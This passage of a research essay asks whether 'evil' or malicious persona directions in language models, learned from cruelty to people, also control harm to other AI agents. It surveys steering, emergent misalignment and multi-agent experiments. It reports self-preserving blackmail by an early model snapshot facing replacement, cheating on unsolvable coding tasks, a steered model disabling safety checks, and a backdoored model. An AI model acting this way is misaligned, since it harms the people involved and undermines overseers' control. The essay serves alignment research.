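# Do malicious persona directions govern harm aimed at other AI agents?

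## What is a malicious persona direction, and why might the victim matter?

A malicious persona direction is a pattern in a large language model's internal activity that is associated with cruel or harmful answers. To find one, researchers have a model answer the same questions cruelly and kindly, average the numbers it computes in each case, and subtract the kind average from the cruel one. Adding the pattern to the model's activity while it writes tends to make its answers crueller. The pattern's strength is a rough measure of malice.

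In the published versions of this procedure, the victims are people. But language models now also negotiate, compete and share tasks with other AI systems, and they can harm those systems, for instance by destroying a rival's payoff or punishing a partner far beyond any benefit to themselves. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a direction learned from cruelty to people also governs this kind of harm, so most of the relevant evidence comes from work with a different aim.

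The concern behind the question comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that researches how to reduce the risk of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, an earlier plan for the charity's empirical work, was mainly concerned with the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) adds motives for causing suffering outside conflict, and so gives more weight to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. It treats these traits as parts of personas, which are bundles of traits that occur together in a model's training text. Training that brings out some traits in a bundle may bring out the others too. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) acknowledges that this approach could fail, because heavy optimisation might fix a system's propensities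 regardless of persona, future systems might have personas unlike any human character, or "persona" might be the wrong unit of analysis.

Taylor's scenario involves conflict between AI systems, but the usual way to locate malice inside a model starts from text about hurting people.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The activation at a layer is the list after that layer has added its result. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) study Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, and focus on layer 20, where they found the effects stable and easy to interpret.

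A list of several thousand numbers can also be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. The working assumption is that some high-level traits correspond, at least roughly, to single arrows, so that moving the activation along the arrow strengthens the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed such arrows through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They regard an arrow as a useful summary, not a complete account of the mechanism. They also point out that "persona" has no precise definition. In practice it means a behavioural disposition that a researcher can describe in a sentence or two and score with a rubric.

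### How researchers extract a direction

The method comes from Chen and colleagues (2025). Sun and Zhang use it for altruism, and the same steps work for malice with different descriptions and prompts.

1. They wrote a trait description. Altruistic responses, in their wording, emphasise benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker and with no return expected.
2. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering time.
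3. They put instructions in front of each dilemma. Five prefixes called for selfless answers and five for self-interested ones, which makes 500 combinations of prefix and question.
4. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, score every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. A pair stayed in the data only if the response meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and its opposite scored below 50.
5. They ran Qwen over the finished responses and recorded its activations at every layer, averaged over all the tokens of each response.
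6. They subtracted the self-interested activation from the altruistic one in each pair, and averaged the differences.

As a formula, for one layer:

$$x = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(P_i - N_i\right)$$

$S$ is the set of pairs that passed the filter, $P_i$ is the average activation for the trait-expressing response in pair $i$, and $N_i$ is the average for the opposite response. Because both responses answer the same question, much of what they have in common cancels. The arrow $x$ keeps whatever differed consistently across the pairs, including differences the researchers did not intend.

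A malicious direction starts from a description of cruelty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take the trait "evil" from Chen and colleagues and define it as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, or cause suffering to humans out of malice". OLMo-3 in its raw form does not follow instructions, so they describe a character, Alex, as either malevolent or caring, and let the model continue sentences about him. One begins with Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, full of cash. In an evil continuation, he keeps the money and returns the empty wallet.

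The filter passed 72 per cent of the pairs generated with character descriptions, 28 per cent of those generated with short stories and 14 per cent of those generated with dialogues. All later steps therefore depend on what the scoring model counts as evil. Two human raters agreed with the model's evil ratings in 93 and 97 per cent of comparisons, but each comparison set a response the model had scored below 20 against one it had scored above 70, so the check did not test borderline cases.

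The recipe sometimes fails because the model won't produce examples of the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open models. One, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce any evil examples when the word "evil" appeared in its instructions, which left nothing to subtract from. They instead extracted the direction from a publicly available variant that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral. When they added that direction to the original model, its evil score rose to about 62 out of 100 at the best setting. The standard deviation was 44, which on a 100-point scale means that the answers must have clustered near the two ends, with many highly malicious and many others showing almost no malice.

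### Steering and projection

Once a direction exists, there are two basic things to do with it. Steering changes the activation while the model writes:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta x$$

Here $a$ is the model's own activation, $\tilde{a}$ is the altered one that the later layers receive, and $\beta$ sets the strength. A positive $\beta$ pushes towards the trait and a negative one pushes away from it. Projection leaves the model alone and measures how far its activation lies along the direction:

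$$\text{score} = \langle a, x \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

Suppose, for example, that activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that the cruel responses averaged $(3, 1)$ and the kind ones $(1, 1)$. The direction is then $(2, 0)$. An activation of $(2, 5)$ has a projection score of $2 \times 2 + 5 \times 0 = 4$. Steering with $\beta = 0.5$ moves it to $(3, 5)$. A third operation, ablation, removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction, which gives $(0, 5)$. None of these operations changes the second number, which is unrelated to cruelty in this example.

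In practice, steering is messier because a strong push moves the activation to values it never takes in normal use. Sun and Zhang tried values of $\beta$ from −5 to 5 and base most of their analysis on the range from −3 to 3. Towards the extremes, the model's reasoning and its final choice stopped matching, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Values of $\beta$ from different papers also can't be compared directly, because the vectors differ in length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues address this by expressing the push as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. For evil in OLMo-3 they used 0.5, which is a large push, half as long as a typical activation.

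Pushes of this size might produce the same effects whichever direction is used. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this with random directions and with directions built from their own data after shuffling the "evil" and "harmless" labels. Both left trait scores nearly unchanged, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large. Zeng and colleagues ran no such controls, so some of the effect they report could come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

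### Malice, self-interest and spite

"Malicious" covers several motives, and for games and negotiations it helps to have a definition in terms of payoffs. Let an agent's utility be

$$U = \text{own payoff} - s \times \text{other's payoff}$$

The number $s$ measures the agent's spite. An agent with $s = 0$ is indifferent to what the other party gets, and one with negative $s$ is altruistic. An agent with positive $s$ values the other party's loss in itself and is willing to give up some of its own payoff to cause it.

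Economists and biologists have used versions of this for some time. In *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, Karev (2024) discusses a 2003 model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which each player's payoff falls by a fraction $\beta$ of the opponent's. This $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is called the "degree of spite" and is unrelated to the steering coefficient. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) instead puts weight $1 - \alpha$ on a bidder's own payoff and $\alpha$ on the competitors' losses. With one competitor, this is equivalent to $s = \alpha / (1 - \alpha)$. A bidder with $\alpha = 1$ cares only about the competitor's losses.

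One of the games in Sun and Zhang's set lets the model pay $5 to make its counterpart lose $15. Paying changes $U$ by $-5 + 15s$, so an agent with this utility pays only if $s$ is above one third. But the counterpart in this game has just taken $15 more than its share from a common pool, so a model that pays may be punishing unfairness without generally preferring that others lose.

*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) uses a weaker notion of spite, in which agents maximise their own payoff first and reduce the payoffs of others only where this doesn't lower their own. Such an agent would never pay the $5. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 report by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk, singles out spite because a willingness to accept a loss in order to harm others could draw AI systems into conflicts in which both sides lose. It defines an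 agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, the agent is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Its examples include hostility to everyone, vengefulness towards those who have done wrong, and hostility to the members of a particular group.

An "evil" direction is less closely related to $s$ than the word suggests. In the wallet example, someone who keeps the cash is richer by exactly that amount, so a perfectly selfish agent with $s = 0$ would keep it too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers that steering produced by motive, using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four categories of harm as a means to an end, harm after a blow to one's pride, harm in the service of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm as a means to an end was the most common, whichever kind of text the direction came from. So a direction could make a model more likely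 to steal and manipulate without making it any more willing to give something up to make someone else lose. This problem arises even when the victim is a person rather than a machine.

### Why the victim might matter

Every stage of the method refers to people. The definition of evil mentions humans, and the scenarios are about neighbours, friends and coworkers. The scoring model uses a description of malice towards people, so a response that torments a chatbot could well get a low score and be filtered out.

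Suppose, for simplicity, that the difference between cruel and kind responses is the sum of two components. One, $g$, is common to harming anyone, and the other, $k$, is specific to harming people, such as by playing on fear, shame or physical pain. The recipe returns $g + k$. More examples with human victims will not separate the components, because both are present in every such example. Steering with $g + k$ makes a model crueller to people whichever component is larger, so a direction can pass every test with human victims and still consist mostly of $k$. Such a direction may have little effect when the model is dealing with another program.

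Directions built from human cases may also affect how a model treats other AI agents, but the evidence is weak. Sun and Zhang built an altruism direction from dilemmas about helping people, and it also raised the amounts the model gave to "Agent 2", a label that could refer to a human or a machine. Malice also may not be the opposite of altruism. Pushing against the altruism direction had only weak and inconsistent effects, and Sun and Zhang suspect that selfishness has a separate direction.

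So there are three possible answers to the question of what controls harm to AI counterparts.

Under *shared control*, one direction drives harm to both humans and AIs. A monitor calibrated on cruel answers to people would then also detect hostility in a negotiation between two models. The persona view gives this hypothesis some support. If traits occur together, and the characters who are cruel to people in novels and forum threads are mostly unpleasant to everyone, then a model that takes on such a character should also be unpleasant to its AI rivals.

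Under *separate control*, one direction governs harm to humans and another governs harm to AIs, so removing the first leaves the second in place. The argument about bundles can also support this view. Many considerate people get angry at machines, and deleting a program is not a sign of bad character. If the training text links mistreatment of software only loosely to cruelty, a model will probably not learn to represent them together. Both this argument and the one for shared control are conjectures about what the training text contains.

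Under *gated control*, there is one malicious direction, but its effect depends on who the victim is, or on who the model has been told the victim is. In the payoff formula, $s$ takes one value for a human counterpart and another for an AI. The label "AI" might reduce harm by making it seem pointless, or increase it by removing an inhibition. Macé and colleagues describe a similar group-specific spite in humans, in whom a general wish to do others serious harm is rare but a wish to harm members of an outgroup is more widespread. Language models might pick up this pattern, since they learn from what people write. It is at least technically possible for a malicious direction to activate conditionally. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a deliberately backdoored model whose projections onto an evil direction rose only when the input contained a trigger.

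The angle between a direction extracted from cruelty to people and one extracted from cruelty to AIs cannot alone settle whether the same direction governs both. The angle is usually measured by its cosine, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil direction from character descriptions, from dialogues and from stories, with the same kind of victim each time. All the pairwise cosines were below 0.5, which means angles of more than 60 degrees, yet the directions had largely similar effects. Without steering, evil scores averaged 1.6 out of 100. Each direction raised them by 10 to 13 points on average across the three formats, and the increase was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations, the exception being the dialogue direction applied to stories. Zeng and colleagues conclude more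 generally that a direction that works need not be the only representation of its trait, or a complete one. A human-victim direction and an AI-victim direction could therefore be separated by a wide angle and still control the same behavior. A more informative test is whether steering with the human-victim direction changes what a model does to an AI.

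## What could a direction learned from cruelty to people encode?

A direction learned from cruel and kind answers may encode rudeness, subject matter or the voice of a certain kind of character, as well as intent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a direction by the same kind of subtraction, from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses. Because that direction may partly encode content or style, the paper uses it only to trace what happens inside the network, not as a direct measure of misalignment.

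Even a direction with no trace of style could encode several different things, and these lead to different predictions about an AI victim.

The direction could encode a general wish to harm. In the payoff formula, this would be a positive $s$ that stays the same whoever the counterpart is. A model steered with such a direction should give up some of its own payoff to reduce an AI's payoff about as readily as a person's. It should do so without provocation, both in conversation and in a purely numerical game.

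The direction could instead encode a villain role, so that steering makes the model write as a bad character. How the model treats other AIs then depends on how such characters treat machines in the training text. Cartoon villains mistreat their robots as well as people. But fiction also has many evil AIs that are hostile to humanity, and a model playing one of those might treat another AI as an ally, in which case steering would make it less harmful to other AIs.

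Anger usually has a cause and a target. If the direction encodes anger, a steered model should retaliate against an AI that cheated it, perhaps disproportionately, and mostly leave an uninvolved AI alone.

The direction could encode reduced sympathy for humans, which would remove a restraint on harm without adding a motive for it. A model with less sympathy might steal, as in the wallet example, but it would have no reason to accept a loss just to harm someone else. If the model's restraint towards AIs comes from somewhere else, or it has no such restraint, this direction won't change how it treats them. If its sympathy is general, steering would make it exploit AIs more, but still not harm them out of spite.

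A real direction may well mix all four.

### Shared and separate parts

Shared and separate control are two ends of a range, and a small extension of the earlier example makes this precise. Let $g$ be the part common to harming anyone, $u$ the part specific to human victims (the earlier $k$), and $w$ the part specific to AI victims, with all three at right angles to one another. The human-victim and AI-victim directions are then

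$$d_H = g + u, \qquad d_A = g + w$$

and their cosine depends on how large $g$ is compared with the rest:

$$\cos(d_H, d_A) = \frac{|g|^2}{|d_H|\,|d_A|}$$

If $g$ has length 1 and $u$ and $w$ have length 2, then $d_H$ and $d_A$ both have length $\sqrt{5}$ and the cosine between them is 0.2. Removing the component of $d_A$ along $d_H$ leaves $d_A$ with $\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2}$, or 98 per cent, of its length. If $g$ has length 2 and $u$ and $w$ have length 1, the cosine is 0.8 and $d_A$ keeps 60 per cent of its length.

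It's tempting to call the pair with cosine 0.2 nearly separate control and the pair with cosine 0.8 mostly shared control. But that depends on which part causes the harm. Writing $c$ for the cosine, ablation turns $d_A$ into

$$(1 - c)\,g - c\,u + w$$

If $w$ alone makes the model harm AIs, ablating $d_H$ does not prevent that harm, even when the cosine is 0.8, because it leaves $w$ intact. If $g$ alone causes the harm, ablating $d_H$ removes 20 per cent of $g$ when the cosine is 0.2 and 80 per cent when it is 0.8. In that second case, steering with $d_H$ adds as much $g$ as steering with $d_A$ at the same strength, so the two directions would raise harm to AIs equally, even with an angle of 78 degrees between them.

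Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a case in which the cosine between two directions was a poor guide to causal influence. They trained one copy of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and extracted a misalignment direction from each. The directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of −0.04. Removing the code direction from the medical model made it significantly more misaligned, although the geometry suggested there would be very little effect. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned. Perhaps the code direction overlapped with something that was limiting the medical model's misalignment, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

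### Gating

Under gated control, the human-victim and AI-victim directions could be identical, with a cosine of 1, and still have unequal effects. Let $p$ be the probability that the model makes a harmful move against victim $v$, and suppose that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_v + m_v \times \text{projection}$$

$b_v$ sets the model's chance of harming a given kind of victim when the projection is zero, and $m_v$ sets how strongly the projection affects that chance. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent chance of harming either kind of victim, and that $m_v$ is 1 for humans and 0.2 for AIs. Raising the projection by 5 then increases the chance of harm to about 60 per cent for a human and just under 3 per cent for an AI. If $m_v$ were negative for AIs, raising the projection would make the model less likely to harm them, as with an evil machine that spares other machines.

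Unequal percentages don't prove there is a gate, however. If $m_v$ is 1 for both victims but the model starts with a 0.01 per cent chance of harming an AI, the same push raises that chance to about 1.5 per cent. The direction works equally well for both victims, but the model was less likely to harm the AI to begin with.

In the formula, the gate acts after the direction, when later layers combine the direction with information about the victim. The gate could also act earlier, so that the direction never activates when the model represents its counterpart as an AI. The backdoored model whose "evil" projection rose only when a trigger was present worked roughly like this. Steering bypasses an early gate because it adds the direction regardless of how the model represents its counterpart. Steering could therefore raise harm to humans and AIs equally, even in a model that harms only humans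 without steering. Comparing the unsteered model's projections for human and AI counterparts would reveal the difference.

### The toxic persona feature

The best-known evidence for a villain role comes from OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then looked for what had changed inside the model.

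They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with its own direction. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations from before the model was trained as a chatbot. They then ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad training, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, and tuned the strength of each so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Ten features remained. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona", was number 10 in the ranking.

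Unlike the method in the previous section, this one did not use written pairs of cruel and kind answers. The feature was already in the autoencoder's dictionary, and the test for malice was used only to select it. The direction is therefore less likely to reflect only the quirks of one set of prompts.

The feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable people. One of the strongest examples was a wartime conversation in which airmen joke about firing on mansions. In chat data, it was active on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model drop its rules, and especially on those that give the model a lawless character to play. Wang and colleagues compared these character prompts with other jailbreaks, such as requests for harmful advice presented as historical research. In 93 per cent of random pairings, the character prompt activated the feature more strongly. A general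 wish to harm would not obviously explain such a consistent difference between kinds of jailbreak.

Steering with the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained copies. When offered a wish, the steered model asked for unlimited power over everyone's life and death. Wang and colleagues describe its style as that of a comically evil character. Steering with the feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, although a feature related to sarcasm did lead to factual errors.

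They also found a plausible reason why training on bad advice brings out this character. Adding the feature to the original model made it better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice. Taking on the character therefore immediately gives a model some of the improvement in prediction that training would produce, and the character's other traits come with it.

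All of this supports the view that such directions at least partly encode the villain role, but it doesn't establish how the villain treats machines. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Their 44 questions cover eight categories, including health, dangerous activities, vulnerable users and opinions on humans, but none of these categories concerns harm to another AI. In a side experiment, steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o more likely to disable safety checks that stood in the way of its task. This is the closest they came to testing a non-human target, but a safety check is software, not another agent that could be harmed.

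### Anger and desperation

More direct evidence about anger comes from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated this first stage on the much smaller open model Llama 3.1 8B and also found directions for specific emotions. This supports the existence of the vectors, but the reproduction doesn't cover their effects on harmful behaviour.

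To test those effects, the researchers gave the model the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from company emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early snapshot of the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs without steering, though the released version rarely does. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate and steering with "calm" lowered it. Steering with "desperate" also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its reasoning.

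None of this requires spite. A blackmailer who wants to avoid being replaced gains from the threat, so even an agent with $s = 0$ might make it.

Anger had a less regular effect. Moderate steering toward anger raised the rate of blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which hurt the executive but gave up its only leverage. This looks more like harm for its own sake. But strong steering also disrupts reasoning, and a model that plans badly might do the same thing without caring whether the executive suffers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

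Steering against "nervous" also increased blackmail, so a model can become more harmful by losing an inhibition, without becoming more hostile. The reduced-sympathy account relies on this kind of change.

The blackmail scenario includes a rival AI that is due to take over the assistant's job. But the researchers counted only blackmail of the human executive, so the results don't show whether anger or desperation would have led the model to attack its replacement.

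In a negotiation between two AIs, it also matters whose anger a vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, for instance a user who is cheerful about ignoring chest pains. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their activity just before the assistant's reply. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message.

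The model keeps the two speakers' emotions apart, but these vectors distinguish them by position in the text. The same "angry" vector can reflect the user's anger at one token and the assistant's at another, and it doesn't track any one party through the conversation. A monitor that detects a high "angry" projection in a negotiation may therefore be detecting the other side's anger.

Steering results are similarly ambiguous. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "hostile" vector to the words describing a task, the model became less willing to choose that task. The vector seems to have made the task look unpleasant, which is different from making the model hostile. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent an emotion while attributing it to a character or a user, and that successful steering does not show whose emotion it is. In a game, steering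 towards anger could make a model hostile, or it could make the model expect hostility from its counterpart and strike first. Researchers have built separate directions for a model's own conduct and its expectations of others.

### Callousness without a wish to harm

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, offer some evidence that a loss of sympathy can occur without other antisocial traits. They steered Llama 3.3 70B with three features that were more active when it answered personality questions as a manipulative character than when it answered as a considerate one. On a questionnaire with a five-point scale, the model's callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its score for understanding other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. It became more likely to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage, but no more likely to let a colleague take the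 blame or to hide a defect from a car buyer.

Enjoyment of others' suffering also rose, from 1.25 to 2.33, so the steered model wasn't purely indifferent. Indifference leads to exploitation when it is beneficial, while enjoyment of suffering could lead to spite.

Berg and Lulla report a very large standardised effect on behaviour because five repeated runs of the same model barely differed from one another, but the average score rose only from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5. Steering in the opposite, supposedly kinder direction also made the model more willing to endorse harm in moral dilemmas. Endorsement rose from 20 to 40 per cent in dilemmas where the harm brings little benefit. This suggests that some of the changes come from disturbing the model.

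Most of the potential victims in these tests are colleagues, customers, partners or children. One dilemma concerns animal testing for medical research, and steering did not change the model's answer. Steering also didn't change the answers to four other dilemmas with human victims and a similar trade-off between harm and benefit, so the lack of effect may have had nothing to do with the victims being animals.

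### Does broad misalignment favour shared control?

Emergent misalignment provides the most natural argument that the same direction controls harm to both people and AI agents. If training on bad medical advice makes a model praise tyrants, the model has apparently learned something much more general than bad medicine, and it would be odd for something so general to apply only to human victims.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest support for this argument. A subspace is a small set of directions, here four for each subject area. Nadaf found them in Qwen2.5-14B by having the model read the same response twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations could not come from the response itself.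 The subspaces for four unrelated areas overlapped by about 51 per cent on average, while random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.1 per cent.

Nadaf then removed the shared structure from the activations throughout training on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the structure to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented that learning and not just its generalisation. Nadaf also contrasted recklessness with caution, and recklessness is closer to reduced sympathy than to malice, because a reckless adviser doesn't care enough about the harm.

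Li and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested twelve combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's activation space. Answers to more distant prompts were less evil after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved misalignment on average. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but neither was close to the direction from insecure code.

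The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf's published misaligned models were all trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and Li and colleagues also find that models trained on those subjects resemble one another. The findings differ more on code. Nadaf's subspace for code overlaps with the others, but Nadaf derived it by describing a reckless speaker to an unaltered model, while Li and colleagues extracted theirs from a model that had learned to write insecure code. When Nadaf trained Qwen on insecure code, at most about 5 per cent of its answers were misaligned, no more than after training on the same code with an educational purpose. The evidence for a common structure is therefore good for bad advice but weak for code.

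The larger problem is that these "broad" tests vary the subject but hardly vary the victim. Li and colleagues selected their prompts from requests people had made to chatbots. Nadaf's main test used eight questions from Betley and colleagues, plus a wider set. Those eight seem to have been unusually good at bringing out misalignment. In the original GPT-4o experiment, the model gave misaligned answers to them 20 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The questions and scoring in Wang and colleagues' main test concern harm to people and society. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) describes the same gap in the great majority of alignment research, which studies one model talking to one human.

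Adding subjects doesn't separate $g$ from $u$ while all the victims are human. It does suggest that the direction isn't specific to medicine or finance, which makes shared control somewhat more plausible than if each subject had its own direction.

Li and colleagues' result on distance also makes this question harder to answer. A one-word move in a game against a program differs from advice to a worried patient in subject, format and victim. If a malicious direction had little effect in the game, any of these three differences could explain it.

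## Do models treat AI counterparts differently from people, and from one another?

A researcher can isolate the effect of the victim by keeping a game the same and changing only the label, meaning what the prompt tells the model about its counterpart. Few experiments compare a human label with an AI label, and more compare two AI labels. The experiments described here can show whether the counterpart's identity affects a model's conduct at all. If it made no difference, gated control would be much harder to believe. However, these experiments did not measure or steer a malicious direction, so they can't show what such a direction controls.

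### Humans and machines compared directly

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) directly compared how models treat humans and AI agents, using the trust game, a standard experiment in behavioural economics. The first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to the second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player can then return some of it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and several open models play as the sender, and told them that the recipient was either a human or a language model agent. Most of the models sent more money to humans. Compared with the original game, Vicuna-33b, an open model, sent $0.40 more when told the recipient was human and $0.84 less when told it was an AI.

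These models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. Each model was also playing a human character with a name, age, job and background, so the results may reflect its prediction of how, for example, an analyst would treat a machine, rather than how the model treats machines when it isn't playing a character.

Sending less money also doesn't have to mean caring less about the recipient. Suppose the sender expects to get back a fraction $r$ of the tripled amount. In terms of the earlier utility formula, where $s$ is the sender's spite, each dollar sent changes the sender's utility by

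$$\Delta U = (3r - 1) - 3s(1 - r)$$

A purely selfish sender, with $s = 0$, sends money if it expects more than a third of the tripled amount to come back. If it expects AIs to return less than humans do, it will send them less, even though its $s$ is the same for both. The dictator game avoids this problem because the recipient can't return anything. Since $r = 0$, sending a dollar increases utility only if $s$ is below −1/3. Xie and colleagues also ran the dictator game, but compared human and AI recipients only in the trust game.

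Models also responded to labels unrelated to machines. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than in the original game when the recipient was a woman and $0.21 less when the recipient was a man.

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested choices with higher stakes. It is based on *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player controls androids in conflict with humans, with the model playing an android. As an introductory example, the researchers gave 12 models three variants of the trolley problem, with 118 samples per model. The percentages below are the share of answers that put human interests first.

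| Dilemma | Lowest model | Highest model | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice an android to save a human | 94.1% | 100% | 0 of 12 |
| Sacrifice an android for intelligence that can save a human | 61.0% | 100% | 0 of 12 |
| Kill an android to obtain information vital to human safety | 0% | 100% | 7 of 12 |

In the first dilemma, the models almost always valued the human's life above the android's. But in the third, most usually refused to kill. GPT-4o mini refused every time and GPT-4.1 mini never did, so even fairly similar models can differ completely. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused in more than 99 per cent of samples, and in one answer objected that the shooting would reinforce the idea that androids are "merely tools without value".

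This suggests that some of the restraint models show towards people extends to machines, or at least to humanlike machines in a story. We can't tell how much, because none of the three dilemmas has a matching version in which the android has to shoot a person for the same information. The third dilemma is also based on a scene in the game that tests whether an android puts its mission above empathy, so a model might refuse because that is what a sympathetic character would do in the scene.

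The main benchmark has 30 scored choices from six chapters of the game. Its "harmlessness" score covers only harm to humans, the same bias as in the definition of "evil" used to extract malicious directions. Shooting the android for information earns +1 because the information protects people, and sparing it earns −1. A model could therefore raise its score by being more willing to kill androids.

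Three quarters of the models also behaved significantly differently when a dilemma appeared in the game, with images and dialogue, than when they read a matched text-only version. Answers to short moral puzzles are therefore a poor guide to how a model would treat another agent in a realistic task.

### How models treat other models

Caviola and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that "inter-AI morality" should be its own field, studying how AI systems view and treat one another and how they ought to. Their proposal distinguishes four scales: pairs of agents, small groups, organisations and populations.

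In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied pairs of models in which one, the responder, could help or protect the other, the recipient. They measured apparent welfare regard, meaning behaviour that looks like concern for the recipient's welfare, whatever causes it. Across seven settings, they tested five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

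| Setting | Situation | What counts as regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A subagent receives hostile comments on its code | Comforting it or reporting the reviewer |
| Peer | Another agent posts that it is struggling with a proof | Comforting it or offering help |
| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that might harm a model, if models can be harmed | Raising concerns, refusing or adding protections |
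| Monitor | One agent uses harsh language towards another | Intervening |
| Computing cluster | The responder's jobs fill all the available time | Giving up jobs so that the recipient's can run |
| Software testing | The responder holds all the testing capacity | Giving some of it away |
| Procurement | The responder holds the whole budget | Giving up a purchase to fund the recipient's list |

On average, Claude showed apparent welfare regard 38 per cent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 per cent of the time. But the ranking depends heavily on the type of help. Grok almost never comforted another agent, yet it gave up 34 per cent of its jobs on the computing cluster, more than any other model. Claude comforted its subagents more often than any other model did, but it shared testing capacity in only 36 per cent of sessions, compared with 86 to 98 per cent for the rest.

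If kind words to AIs are separate from material help in this way, cruel words might also be separate from material harm. A direction extracted from cruel answers could then predict well whether a model insults another agent, but predict poorly whether it destroys that agent's payoff.

The recipient is another model in all seven settings, so the results don't show whether Claude would have been more generous to a person. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to "maintain the core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans" when it deals with other AIs. If training achieves this, the same internal mechanism might restrain harm to both people and AIs, but the experiments can't confirm that without a condition in which the recipient is a person.

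They also can't distinguish indifference from spite. In the software-testing setting, the responder has enough capacity for its own six batches of tests, and the recipient has none. Giving away 12,000 units of capacity costs the responder about one and a half batches and lets the recipient complete all 12 of its own. If each agent's payoff is the number of batches it completes, giving changes the responder's utility by

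$$\Delta U = -1.5 - 12s$$

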